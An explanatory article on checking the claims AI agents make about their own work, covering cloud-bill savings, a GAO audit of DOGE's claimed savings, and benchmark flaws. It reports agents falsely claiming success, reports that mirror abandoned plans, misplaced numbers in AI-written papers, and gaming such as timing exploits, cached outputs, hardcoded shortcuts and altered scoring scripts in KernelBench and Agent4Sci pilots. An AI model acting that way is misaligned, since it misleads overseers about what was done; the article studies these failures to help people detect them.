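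Unplanned findings are still useful. Meta's agent took ten minutes to discover that a metric was double-counting on certain days, even though it had no prepared procedure for that problem. The company can label such findings exploratory and test the promising ones on next month's data. *In Praise of Moderation*, a paper on the use of plans in economics, recommends keeping the results of the plan separate from the final research paper, possibly in a short report. An agent could likewise report the result of every registered claim first, including the failures, and then everything else.

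Registration is also easier for agents than for human researchers. An agent can fill in a form in seconds, so it can register each action just before taking it and doesn't need to foresee a month's work. The form can include the latest data the agent has seen, so that nobody credits it with predicting a fall that had already begun. The company must also keep the forms for actions that achieved nothing, because otherwise the 64% figure applies again.

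### A form for each claim

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has long had to document the savings it credits to its own work. According to GAO's *Performance Measure* (2010), staff could claim a saving only if the agency had completed or substantially completed the action that produced it, generally within the past two fiscal years. They had to show that GAO's work influenced the action and subtract what the agency was already doing. A colleague who hadn't worked on the case then checked the facts. GAO still applies similar rules to benefits it can't express in dollars, and acknowledges that it probably undercounts them because it can't always document the cause.

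Even with these rules, the teams had to correct six of the ten largest claims for 2009 when GAO's inspector general audited them, and the total fell from $26.21 billion to $24.95 billion. One team had counted from the wrong year, which inflated its claim by $728.7 million. Another had claimed $466 million that overlapped with earlier reports. A third had started its count too late and failed to subtract the baseline, and correcting its claim raised it by $1.19 billion.

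The auditors could make these corrections because the teams had kept records. By contrast, the trade publication MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO found the Department of Government Efficiency had given too little information to verify 96% of the savings it claimed. The department's website put those savings at $110 billion in July 2026.

A form for an agent's claim needs six fields: the action, the time, the system record, the expected effect, rival explanations and the evidence. The system record must be a source other than the agent's report, such as a log, invoice or contract, where a checker can confirm the action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans and final reports with the software's log of their actions, using 5,851 coding sessions and 355,942 tool calls. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. The median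 session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

Reports have to be shorter than logs, so they have to leave some actions out. But a model given only the report could reconstruct very little of the work. When it listed the types of action the agent had taken, its list scored 0.20 against the log, where 1 is a perfect match. A report that leaves out a lot is also not a useful warning that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. Reports from sessions where that happened left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

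The comparison with plans is more worrying for pre-registration. Agents' reports tended to match the log when they followed their stated plan, but the further they departed from it, the more their reports resembled the plan they had abandoned. An agent could therefore repeat its registered plan as its report, whatever it actually did. In one session, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files.

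Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied only coding agents, mostly Claude Code. They drew no conclusion about how many claims were false, because their model's judgements of the claims often differed from a human rater's. The omission figure doesn't depend on those judgements, and if the model matched claims to actions too loosely, the true share of actions mentioned is even lower.

Here is the form for the three lines of the invented cloud claim, supposing that the $500,000 bill was for March and the $400,000 bill for April:

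| Field | Idle servers | Cheaper storage | Supplier discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete servers that the agent classed as idle | Move stored files to a cheaper tier | Obtain a lower rate |
| Time | 28 March | 29 to 31 March | New rate from 1 April; no signing date given |
| System record | Supplier's activity log, server list and itemised invoice | Storage inventory by tier and itemised invoice | Signed agreement and the rate on the invoice |
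| Expected effect | $40,000 a month | $25,000 a month, before any fees for moving or retrieving files | $35,000 a month until the discount expires |
| Rival explanations | Engineers or an automatic clean-up would have deleted them; traffic fell | Engineers had already planned the move; teams deleted old files | The supplier lowered the rate for every customer |
| Evidence so far | The agent's report | The agent's report | The agent's report and its email asking for a discount |

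Nobody filled in this form before the agent acted, so the "expected" effects are figures the agent gave afterwards, and a checker should label them that way. The checker can start with the system records, which don't depend on when someone filled in the form.

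## Checking that the work was done and the saving exists

A checker compares each claimed saving with three kinds of record. Tool calls show what the agent tried to do, the system shows what changed, and an invoice or ledger shows how the change affected spending. In the invented cloud example, all three support the claimed saving only for the deleted servers, so the most the agent can have saved through its listed actions falls from $100,000 a month to $40,000.

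### From the claim to the invoice

The checker starts with one claimed action, such as deleting the idle servers, and looks in the transcript for the tool call that carried it out. The call should target the same servers, and the transcript should include the system's reply. The transcript has to come from the software that runs the agent, because an agent that can edit its own log can make it match the report. This step catches work the agent never attempted and work done on the wrong target, such as finished code pushed to the wrong repository. It doesn't show that the command worked, because many systems reply "accepted" when they queue a job, and the job can fail an hour later.

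The checker then matches the call to a change in the end state. After the agent has stopped, the checker queries the server list directly and compares it with a copy from before the agent started. Without the earlier copy, a server that somebody deleted in February looks the same as one the agent deleted in March. The supplier's activity log also helps, because it records which login made each change. This comparison catches rejected commands and changes that someone later reversed, but it misses side effects in systems the checker didn't query.

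Then the checker matches the change to an invoice, ledger or meter that the agent can't write to. A deleted server should stop appearing on the itemised invoice from the day of its deletion. Sometimes the change is real and the money isn't: if the company has prepaid for a server until December, deleting it in March saves nothing before then. This step can still miss a cost that has moved to another account, and it can't show whether the bill would have fallen anyway. (Tampering with the measurement itself needs a separate check.)

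The checker should also list every change made through the agent's login and look for expensive ones missing from the report. Most omissions will be harmless, since reports mention only a small share of an agent's actions, but a new database that costs $8,000 a month should count against the saving.

### What agents report when they fail

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often the end state contradicts an agent's claim of success. One of the two data sources was tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program compares the final state of each run with the state the task called for, regardless of what the agent told the customer. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models and sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message.

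In 616 of the failed runs (36%), the agent told the customer it had done the job. In 753 it admitted that it hadn't or handed the customer to a human, and the other 361 messages were ambiguous. One airline agent confirmed a changed reservation and a $686 refund, but the database had no record of either. Advani sorted the messages by key phrases, which is crude, but a person who read 200 of them agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

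Agents falsely claimed success in about 6% of all runs. That share was low because most runs succeeded; when an airline or shop task failed, the agent claimed success almost half the time. The rate varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action must have worked instead of checking. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, agents claimed success in 3% of failures. The customer's ability to check may explain the lower rate, but only one set of tasks allowed this, and it also differed from the others in other respects.

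The second source was AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated shopping, music and payment apps. Agents can record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. This figure leaves out runs with no status and two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. In many of the false successes, the agent read a lot of data, changed little or nothing and then declared the task complete. A checker can easily look for this, because an agent that claims to have changed something must have made at least one tool call that could have changed it.

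Asking another model to read the transcript was a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench and measured how often each rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.64, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true, and the best score came when Advani removed those messages.

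The AppWorld judges did no better, at 0.54, but that result is weak evidence against them. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed the task, but scored them on how well they told false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both kinds of run, so a judge that correctly marked every run as a failure would also have scored about 0.5. The judges were also older models. FaithDetector, which checks claims one by one against the records, did much better on coding reports.

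A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it hadn't seen in training. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. Advani contrasts this 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision figures imply that nearly half the runs in the judge's sample were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. The classifier did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse. It could help a company decide which reports to check first, but for high-stakes work Advani recommends comparing the agent's record directly with the state of the system.

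An agent can also reach the correct end state by a bad method. Advani cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who found procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check, in 27% to 78% of successful runs on an earlier version of the benchmark. A cloud agent could likewise delete the right servers without the approval it needed, and the company would want to know that even though the saving was real.

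In a smaller test of browser agents, no agent reported that it had failed. A developer gave two models four tasks on web pages and ran each combination 20 times, for 160 runs. After each run, a program compared the page with a success condition that the developer had fixed beforehand and hidden from the agent. The agent failed but reported success in 91 runs, and it reached the step limit without a conclusion in another five.

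All 91 came from three of the tasks, and both models passed the fourth, a login, every time. Four tasks are too few to give a general rate. When the developer cut off the login session midway, one of the models did report the failure in 18 of 20 runs. That failure was more obvious than the ones the agents missed, because the login page came back.

An older model, Llama-3.3-70B, was run separately on the login task. In 34 of 89 runs, the agent logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as a sign that it had succeeded, and then clicked the link. It then reported a successful login, citing the "Login" link that had just reappeared. Searching the tool calls for a login would not have exposed the error, because the agent did log in. The page has to be checked after the agent has stopped, and the same is true of a server list.

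### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An agent can report a real figure but attribute it to the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* checked for this in research papers written by nine AI agents, using the files each agent left behind. Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers, of which 45 weren't results (some were settings, for example). They traced 158 of the other 211 to the right source and could not do so for the remaining 53.

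Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. The other six were missing from the files but weren't necessarily invented, because an agent may compute a number without saving it. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real but misplaced.

One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, but that score belonged to the method it was trying to outperform. Another presented the result of a single run as the average of three. A third reported a computing overhead of 1.57, but the only match for that value was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

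Searching the files for a number therefore proves very little. That test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers built a stricter checker that works in three steps:

1. It collects every entry in the machine-written result files that rounds to the reported number. For a number v with d decimal places, an entry u matches if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^−d. The agent's own prose and code don't count as evidence.
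2. It compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words that label the entry (E). The score is the number of shared words divided by √(number of words in C or E) × √(number of words in C), and it has to reach 0.12.
3. It repeats the search with ten false numbers close to the real one. For 0.4583, these lie between 0.4573 and 0.4593. The real number has to outscore all ten, which makes a chance match unlikely.

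For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under a label containing the same words and accepted the match. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't accept it.

The checker accepted 85 numbers, and annotators had traced 78 of them (92%) to the right source. But it missed about two thirds of the numbers it should have accepted, and most of the numbers it left unverified were traceable. A company that treated an untraced number as proof of a false claim would therefore usually be wrong, though it would have reason to ask for the source. A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

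The checker can avoid much of this work if the agent has to record the source of each number when it writes the report. For an experiment, that means the run's identifier, the file and the field, and whether the number is a single result or an average. For a saving, it means the invoice, the line, the account, the period and the unit. The checker can then open that line and see whether it describes the same thing as the report. Without that record, a checker who searches the cloud records for "$25,000" might find another department's storage charge or a forecast from the supplier's price calculator.

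### An audit of $110 billion in claimed savings

The clearest recent audit of claimed savings examined a government body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was created in January 2025 to cut US federal spending. DOGE listed the savings it claimed on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) compared the page with federal spending databases and agencies' own files. By July 2026 the page listed $61 billion from 13,440 contracts, $49.2 billion from 15,887 grants and $113 million from 264 leases.

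GAO reviewed all the leases and chose 31 contracts and 12 grants for a closer look. It drew them mainly from the largest claims at the agencies with the most reported savings, so the results don't give an error rate for the whole list. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) didn't respond, which left GAO with 21 contracts to examine in detail, from the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services.

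DOGE reported savings of $1,764,530,973 on a defence contract for IT support at more than 700 military medical facilities. It had originally picked the contract for termination, but agreed to leave it alone after defence officials explained the work. Nobody cancelled the contract, reduced its scope or withdrew any money from it, but the $1.76 billion stayed on the page of reported savings. Checking the contract record would have shown that this saving didn't exist.

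Most of the other problems involved contracts that officials really had changed. DOGE's stated method was to take the most the government could ever spend under a contract, including optional extensions, and subtract what it had legally committed so far. The maximum is a ceiling, much like the limit on a credit card. Someone who has spent $2,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit doesn't save $8,000 by cancelling it. GAO therefore looked separately for money that agencies had already committed and then released, which it could count as a saving. Four of the contracts show how far apart the two measures can be:

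| Contract | Saving DOGE reported | Committed money released | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force IT modernisation | $4 billion | $0 | The Air Force cut the $12.5 billion ceiling by $3.75 billion and can raise it again |
| IT support for military medical facilities | $1.76 billion | $0 | Nothing |
| Financial systems for a defence security agency | $28.4 million | $0 | Officials cut the contract, then gave the same contractor $27.4 million for the same work |
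| Support for COVID-19 testing | $0 | $50.2 million | The agency released the money shortly before the contract expired |

For the 21 contracts together, DOGE reported $7.5 billion in savings, while GAO found $77.8 million in released money, or about 1% of that amount. Almost two thirds of the released money came from the COVID-19 contract, for which DOGE had claimed no savings. The final saving could be more than $77.8 million, because a lower contract ceiling may prevent some spending later. It could also be less, because agencies can pay for similar work elsewhere.

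Across the whole list, GAO found no record of termination for 2,503 contracts, which accounted for $27.4 billion of the reported savings. ABC News' *DOGE’s claim of $110B in savings was vastly inflated* (2026) described these savings as "never executed". The evidence doesn't establish that, because agencies may have reduced some of those contracts without terminating them, and officials hadn't updated the records of some USAID contracts. DOGE also departed from its own method, which GAO could reproduce only for contracts that made up 27.5% of the reported contract savings.

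The grants were harder to check because the same formula needs a maximum value for each grant, which the public spending database doesn't contain. GAO tried three other formulas and matched DOGE's figures for 2,334 grants. It couldn't work out how DOGE had reached its numbers for the other 13,553, which accounted for $47.3 billion of the $49.2 billion in claimed savings. More than half of the claimed grant savings came from grants that GAO couldn't find in the database, because the page gave too little information to identify them. GAO can't tell whether the savings are too high or too low, so its finding is that they are unverified, which differs from its finding about the defence contract.

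GAO had good records for the leases and could correct the total. The page gave $113 million, but its own entries added up to $53.5 million. Of the 264 leases, 108 were already being terminated before DOGE existed. After removing these and other errors, GAO arrived at $31.8 million, before subtracting any moving costs or termination fees. In at least one case, an agency changed its mind about leaving a building, but the owner refused to restore the old lease, and the new one costs over $1.5 million a year more.

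DOGE didn't answer GAO's written questions or interview requests and sent no comments on the draft report, so GAO couldn't establish why the figures were wrong or how DOGE had calculated many of them. Elon Musk, who had since left DOGE, and the White House didn't immediately respond to ABC News either. GAO made one recommendation, that the page prominently display the known problems with its data, and still lists it as open.

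A month later, GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations* described a similar problem at the Department of Homeland Security. The department had reported that ending contracts could avoid $10.5 billion in costs, a figure again based on ceilings. Nearly $10 billion of that came from 30 ten-year contracts for IT services and equipment. The department still needed the services, and in fiscal year 2025 it committed $1.7 billion to buying them through other government contracts. The word "could" made this claim more accurate than DOGE's, but readers still needed to know about the replacement contracts.

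An agent can report savings that don't exist. If it cancels an unused option to rent 100 more servers, it may report their full price as a saving, even though nobody was going to rent them. If it closes one software subscription and a team buys a similar one, the cancellation is real, but the cost has moved to another account. A checker should count only spending that the company would otherwise have incurred, and should look in other accounts for spending on the same need.

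### Checking the cloud bill

The agent in the cloud example claimed three monthly savings. Suppose the records show the following:

| Claim | Tool call | End state | Money record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle servers, $40,000 | Commands to delete them on 28 March | The servers are gone, and the log names the agent's login | Their charges are missing from the April invoice | Passes |
| Cheaper storage, $25,000 | A command to move the files on 29 March | The system rejected the move, and the files are still in the old tier | The April invoice charges the old storage rate | Fails |
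| Supplier discount, $35,000 | An email asking for a discount on 30 March | The purchasing department had signed the agreement on 14 March | The lower rate starts on 1 April | Fails |

The storage claim fails because the system rejected the agent's command, so the work was never done. The rejection appears after the command in the transcript, and the storage inventory confirms it. A checker who read only the tool calls would have missed the rejection and accepted the claim.

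The discount is real and appears on the April invoice. But the purchasing department signed the agreement two weeks before the agent's first action, so the agent can't have caused it. A checker who looked only at the invoice would have credited the agent with saving $35,000 a month for requesting a discount the company already had. As with the 108 leases, the dates are enough to reject the claim without a statistical model.

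That leaves $40,000 a month, or $480,000 a year if it lasts, instead of $1.2 million. This is still a gross figure, because an engineer or the automatic clean-up might have deleted the same servers anyway.

The bill fell by $100,000, but the servers and the discount explain only $75,000 of that. The agent's three figures had added up exactly to the fall, but that was no reason to trust them, because an agent that starts with the total and divides it among its actions will always get figures that add up. The unexplained $25,000 could come from lower traffic, or from usage that the supplier hasn't billed yet, in which case the bill didn't really fall by $100,000.

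## Checking the measurement and the baseline

A correct reading from a genuine record can still mislead if the agent changed what the instrument measures, or if the result looks good only because the baseline was too weak. Both problems have occurred repeatedly when AI models tried to speed up programs for GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. Researchers have documented these cases well, partly because anyone with the same chip can time the programs again.

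Most of the evidence comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. In each task, a model receives code written with PyTorch, a library for building AI systems, and writes a replacement that should produce the same output faster. The benchmark compares the outputs, times both programs and divides the original's running time by the replacement's to get the speedup. A speedup of 2 means the replacement takes half as long, and anything below 1 means it is slower.

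### Speedups that came from the timing

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on KernelBench by rewarding it for measured speed. A GPU can work through several queues of operations at once, but KernelBench timed only the main queue. In their first version, 82 of the 250 generated programs moved work to other queues, so the clock stopped while the GPU was still computing. The clock worked and the outputs were correct, but the calculation was no faster than before. The measured overall speedup was 18-fold.

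Instructions in the prompt weren't enough to stop this, so Li and colleagues changed the timing code to wait for every queue. They also found programs that shrank the task, and others that reused earlier results close enough to pass the correctness check. GitHub users spotted another trick, in which the program returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the check read it, after the timer had stopped.

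After the fixes, the average speedup was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold. A few very large gains, up to 120-fold, raised the average. To make the figures more reliable, the researchers timed both programs in random order on a GPU that nothing else was using. During training, they also repeated the measurement on a second GPU whenever a speedup exceeded 3-fold.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even larger false gain. The project had a team of agents speed up three programs used in large language models. In early runs, one program, Fused MoE, sometimes appeared to be more than 1,000 times as fast as the PyTorch version. The testing software reused the same inputs at the same memory address in every round, and the agent's program saved its first output and returned it whenever the same address was used again. The saved output was correct, so it passed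 every check, but this would not help in real use, where the inputs keep changing.

Luo and colleagues then banned such shortcuts in every agent's instructions. Storing results can legitimately save time, so they allowed it where it would also work in practice, as long as the agent reported the speed with and without stored results.

A huge speedup can be legitimate. The same project reports a 1,101-fold speedup for another program, which picks the 2,048 most relevant positions in a text. If the text has no more than 2,048 positions, the program selects them all without scoring any, while the PyTorch version still does the whole calculation. The shortcut gives the right answer for every text that short, including ones the agent has never seen.

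### Speedups over a weak comparison

The final version of Fused MoE was 92.68 times as fast as the PyTorch code. In the official evaluation of a programming contest, it was 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library that experts had already optimised. Both figures can be right, but a company that already uses FlashInfer would get only the smaller gain.

Some of KernelBench's reference code is slow. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by another matrix. The reference code fills in all the zeros and multiplies them too. CUDA-L1's replacement multiplies each row of the second matrix by a single number from the diagonal and is 64 times as fast. The improvement is real, but its size depends as much on how slow the reference code was as on the model's ability.

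In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that their system averaged a 3.13-fold speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49-fold after they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some programs that passed the benchmark's checks showed false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept nearly all the tasks and corrected the test instead. They gave seven models five attempts at each task and counted the fastest correct program. By the original method, the best model, GPT-5.5, achieved an average speedup of 1.43. With a realistic baseline and stricter checks, its average speedup was 0.88, meaning its programs typically took about 14% longer than PyTorch.

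The main change to the baseline was turning on a PyTorch mode called TF32, which takes one line of code. TF32 rounds 32-bit numbers slightly so that PyTorch can multiply matrices on Tensor Cores, which are special circuits in recent Nvidia GPUs. This can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast. The original benchmark left TF32 off, so a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by using TF32 in its own program.

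The other change was that Zhang and colleagues tested every program on KernelBench's original inputs, which were all between 0 and 1, and also on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. This caught a program GPT-5.5 wrote for a task called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The original inputs had no negative numbers, so the correct output was the same as the input. If the input had the exact dimensions used in the test, the program returned it untouched, for a speedup of 374, and otherwise it ran proper code.

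The TF32 setting mattered most for tasks that chain several operations together. On those tasks, TF32 alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs then lowered it to 0.85. For single operations, the new inputs cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90. Two AI judges reviewed the 453 programs that were still faster than PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and four of those turned out to be exploits that the earlier checks had missed.

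The right baseline is whatever the user would otherwise have done. TF32 is less precise, so someone who needs full precision can't use it and should compare against the slower baseline. A company that had never turned TF32 on would get a real speedup over the software it was running, but it could have had much of that speedup by changing one line of code.

The programs can still be useful despite an average of 0.88, because GPT-5.5 beat the stronger baseline on 53% of the tasks and a company can keep the faster program for each task. GPT-5.5 also averaged 1.63 on the chained operations in a number format where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. Unlike Luo and colleagues' agents, the models couldn't test and revise their programs, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5. CUDA-L1 also kept some of its gains against a stronger baseline. Its average speedup was still 2.77 when Li and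 colleagues let PyTorch optimise its own code automatically, although for complete AI models it fell from 2.96 to 1.98.

Speed figures also don't measure memory use. Of GPT-5.5's correct programs, 28% had higher peak memory use than the PyTorch version. Its programs saved memory on 82% of the single operations but on only 36% of the complete AI models. A program that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory may crash, or force a company to rent a bigger GPU.

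### An agent that did nothing

Interpreting an agent's pass on a benchmark also involves a causal claim, that the agent passed because it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) split this claim into two conditions in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability. Outcome validity means that the grader awards a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. For example, a driving test in an empty car park would lack task validity, because someone could complete it without being able to drive in traffic. A test would lack outcome validity if the examiner awarded passes without watching the driving.

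The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

The simplest failure was in tau-bench, an earlier version of tau2-bench with only airline and retail tasks. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, reads the rules and refuses. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passed any agent that didn't change it. Impossible requests made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, and an agent that sent only empty replies passed all the impossible ones. That agent scored higher on the airline tasks than an agent running on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

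A do-nothing baseline, the score an agent gets by taking no action, would have exposed the problem before anyone published a result. Under the checklist, benchmark developers should report this baseline. The baseline would not have revealed a second flaw in tau-bench. On a few tasks, the grader only searched the agent's reply for certain text, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database.

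Flaws can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. Thirteen of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser stopped working because websites changed after the developers wrote the tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause. The grader had counted the attack as successful whenever the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not carried it out. Correcting this removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points. The 38% figure for tau-bench applies to the version they audited, and they warn that later revisions may give different results. Anyone who quotes a score from a newer version can check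 by running the empty agent on that version.

### What 60% minus 38% means

Suppose an agent passes 60% of those airline tasks. Subtracting the 38% do-nothing rate gives a gain over inaction of 22 percentage points, but the agent may have solved many more than 22% of the tasks.

Take 100 tasks, of which an idle agent passes 38 and fails 62. Let *a* be the number of those 62 that the working agent passes. Let *b* be the number of the 38 that it fails, for instance by changing a ticket it should have left alone. Its total is then

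a + (38 − b) = 60, so a − b = 22.

Many combinations fit:

| Passes among the 62 tasks that need action (a) | Failures among the 38 that don't (b) | Total passes | Gain over inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 60 | 22 |
| 30 | 8 | 60 | 22 |
| 60 | 38 | 60 | 22 |

The count of 22 solved tasks among those that need action is exact only if the agent passed every impossible task. Some of its passes on the impossible tasks may also be genuine. An agent that reads the rules and refuses has solved the task, but one that crashes gets the same mark. Depending on how many of those passes were correct refusals, the agent may have solved anywhere from 22% to 60% of all the tasks.

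A tester can run the working agent and the idle one on the same task and see both outcomes, which the researchers in Ann's aspirin trial could not do. Comparing the two lists of passes gives *a* and *b* directly, apart from some variation between runs. The transcripts show which refusals came after the agent had looked up the rules.

A company deciding whether to switch the agent on may well want the 22-point figure, because tasks the agent spoiled count against the agent there. Someone who wants to know what the agent can do needs the longer analysis.

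### Shortcuts in AutoLab and other benchmarks

An agent can also earn a high score through real work that doesn't involve the ability being tested. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for this in 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. They checked whether the benchmark had left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. They did not count cases where an agent opened a hidden answer file but didn't use it.

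Misleading credit was found in 24 of the 36 AutoLab records. One task asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted a published solution with 60 comparisons and got full marks, but its record shows no search by the agent itself. A company that needed a sorting network would be happy with that solution, so the score is misleading only as evidence that the agent can discover one.

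The rate was about the same in a science benchmark, where agents often found the source paper and copied its answer, but it was far lower elsewhere, and five sets of records contained no such cases. Shao and colleagues chose some of the other sets because they looked suspicious, so the rates in those sets don't describe whole benchmarks. An AI judge classified the records, and people also labelled 53 of those from the science benchmark. The judge flagged 31 of the 53, and 29 of those were real cases. It missed nine others, so the counts may be too low.

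Where they could, the researchers measured the size of the effect by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it:

G = S(exploit) − S(intended).

G is a causal effect in the same sense as Y(1) − Y(0), with the shortcut as the treatment. In the five cases where both scores were available, each on a scale from 0 to 1, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The largest value came from WildClawBench, where an empty submission had received full credit.

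Another case shows why a benchmark should compare agents with a simple rule as well as with an idle agent. The task was to work out from data which variables cause which, and the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. Shao and colleagues built a test solution that only let earlier variables cause later ones, and its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. This shows that an agent can score well without much causal reasoning. An idle agent would have scored badly, so the do-nothing baseline would not have revealed the problem.

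### Tools that report changes they never made

A score also depends on the software that the agent operates. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang examined 34 tools from four agent benchmarks. Each tool was supposed to change something, such as a booking or a medical record. They checked most of the tools by translating the tool's description into conditions that a computer can check, calling the tool, and comparing the system before and after. They confirmed defects in seven tools.

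The most serious problem was in MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system. When an agent submits a new entry, the tool replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code changes the record. The designers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but the agent isn't told. On the 150 tasks that call for a change, the grader looks for the success message and checks the content of the request, but never reads the record afterwards. The published success rates on these tasks, which go up to 71%, therefore measure how often agents wrote a correct request, which is a useful skill, but not how often they updated a record.

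A defect in a benchmark doesn't necessarily change any scores. In tau2-bench, one tool adds data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but somebody had disabled the check, so the tool would also add data to a suspended line and bill the customer for it. The graders for 1,135 of the 2,285 telecom tasks read information that this defect could affect, but none of the benchmark's reference solutions uses the tool on a suspended line.

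Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote 1,120 action sequences that triggered a defect in a tool. The grader passed all of them before the researchers repaired the tool and failed all of them afterward. This shows that the grader can reward a wrong action, but not that it has ever done so for a real agent. The version they audited still had the defect.

The audit can't be used to estimate a general error rate, because the researchers chose some tools they already knew were faulty. AgentDojo was the only benchmark with a broad range of tools in which they audited every relevant one, and at least five of those 25 tools behaved differently from their descriptions. Their automatic checker also missed most of the defects they planted to test it.

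### A separate evaluator in Agent4Sci

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents try to improve the best published machine-learning models on scientific problems such as forecasting forest carbon. In a pilot with 12 tasks, each agent received the original research code and all the data, and reported its own score. Agents gamed the evaluation severely on five tasks. Some reported results on a favourable part of the test data or used the test data to choose a model. Others altered the scoring script or wrote the answers directly into the program. The researchers add that this may not have been deliberate, because the original code often lacked a clear metric or a fixed division of the data.

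For their main study, Agent4Sci, Zhong and colleagues divided the work among three agents. The first improved the model but could see only the training and validation data. The second ran the finished model on test data that the first had never seen. The third read the record of the whole run to look for gaming and flagged none. This is some evidence that there was none, because auditors from three model families had caught every known case in the pilot, but the study can't rule out subtler forms. The researchers had also repaired the code and the data splits before the main study, so the separate evaluator may not be the only reason no gaming was found.

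On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one of four agents beat the published model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, at 10.4%, but two benchmarks account for more than half of that. Its median improvement was about 5.6%, and on two other benchmarks it made the model slightly worse.

The natural simple way to check how much of a result needed an agent is to compare it with a tuning-only baseline, in which a program automatically searches for better settings without changing the method. Zhong and colleagues included one in their study. It matters because their run records show that tuning settings was the most common strategy for all three agents they analysed, and ideas specific to the scientific problem were rare. One agent repeatedly described a standard way of adjusting the learning rate as a creative breakthrough in its notes.

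Some of the largest gains involved changes that ordinary tuning of the original model's settings would not have found. On a task to find cones on Mars, Claude Opus replaced the detection model with a more suitable one and raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4. On a task about electrical power networks, it cut the error by 64%, partly by adding the evaluation metric to the training objective.

### Tests for live work

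A company can apply the same tests to an agent that works on its real systems, starting by running the savings formula on months when no agent was working. In the invented cloud example, the agent subtracted the new bill from the previous one. The bill fell from $450,000 to $440,000 once in the six months before the agent started, so the formula would have shown a saving of $10,000 with no agent working. The company needs other methods to estimate what the April bill would have been without the agent.

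The next step is to compare the agent with a simple fixed rule. For the cloud bill, the rule could be a script that deletes every server whose processor has been almost unused for 30 days. Suppose the script would have found $28,000 of the $40,000 in idle servers that the agent deleted. The company shouldn't automatically subtract that $28,000 from the agent's savings, because it might never have run the script. But it knows that it could get most of the savings without paying for an agent.

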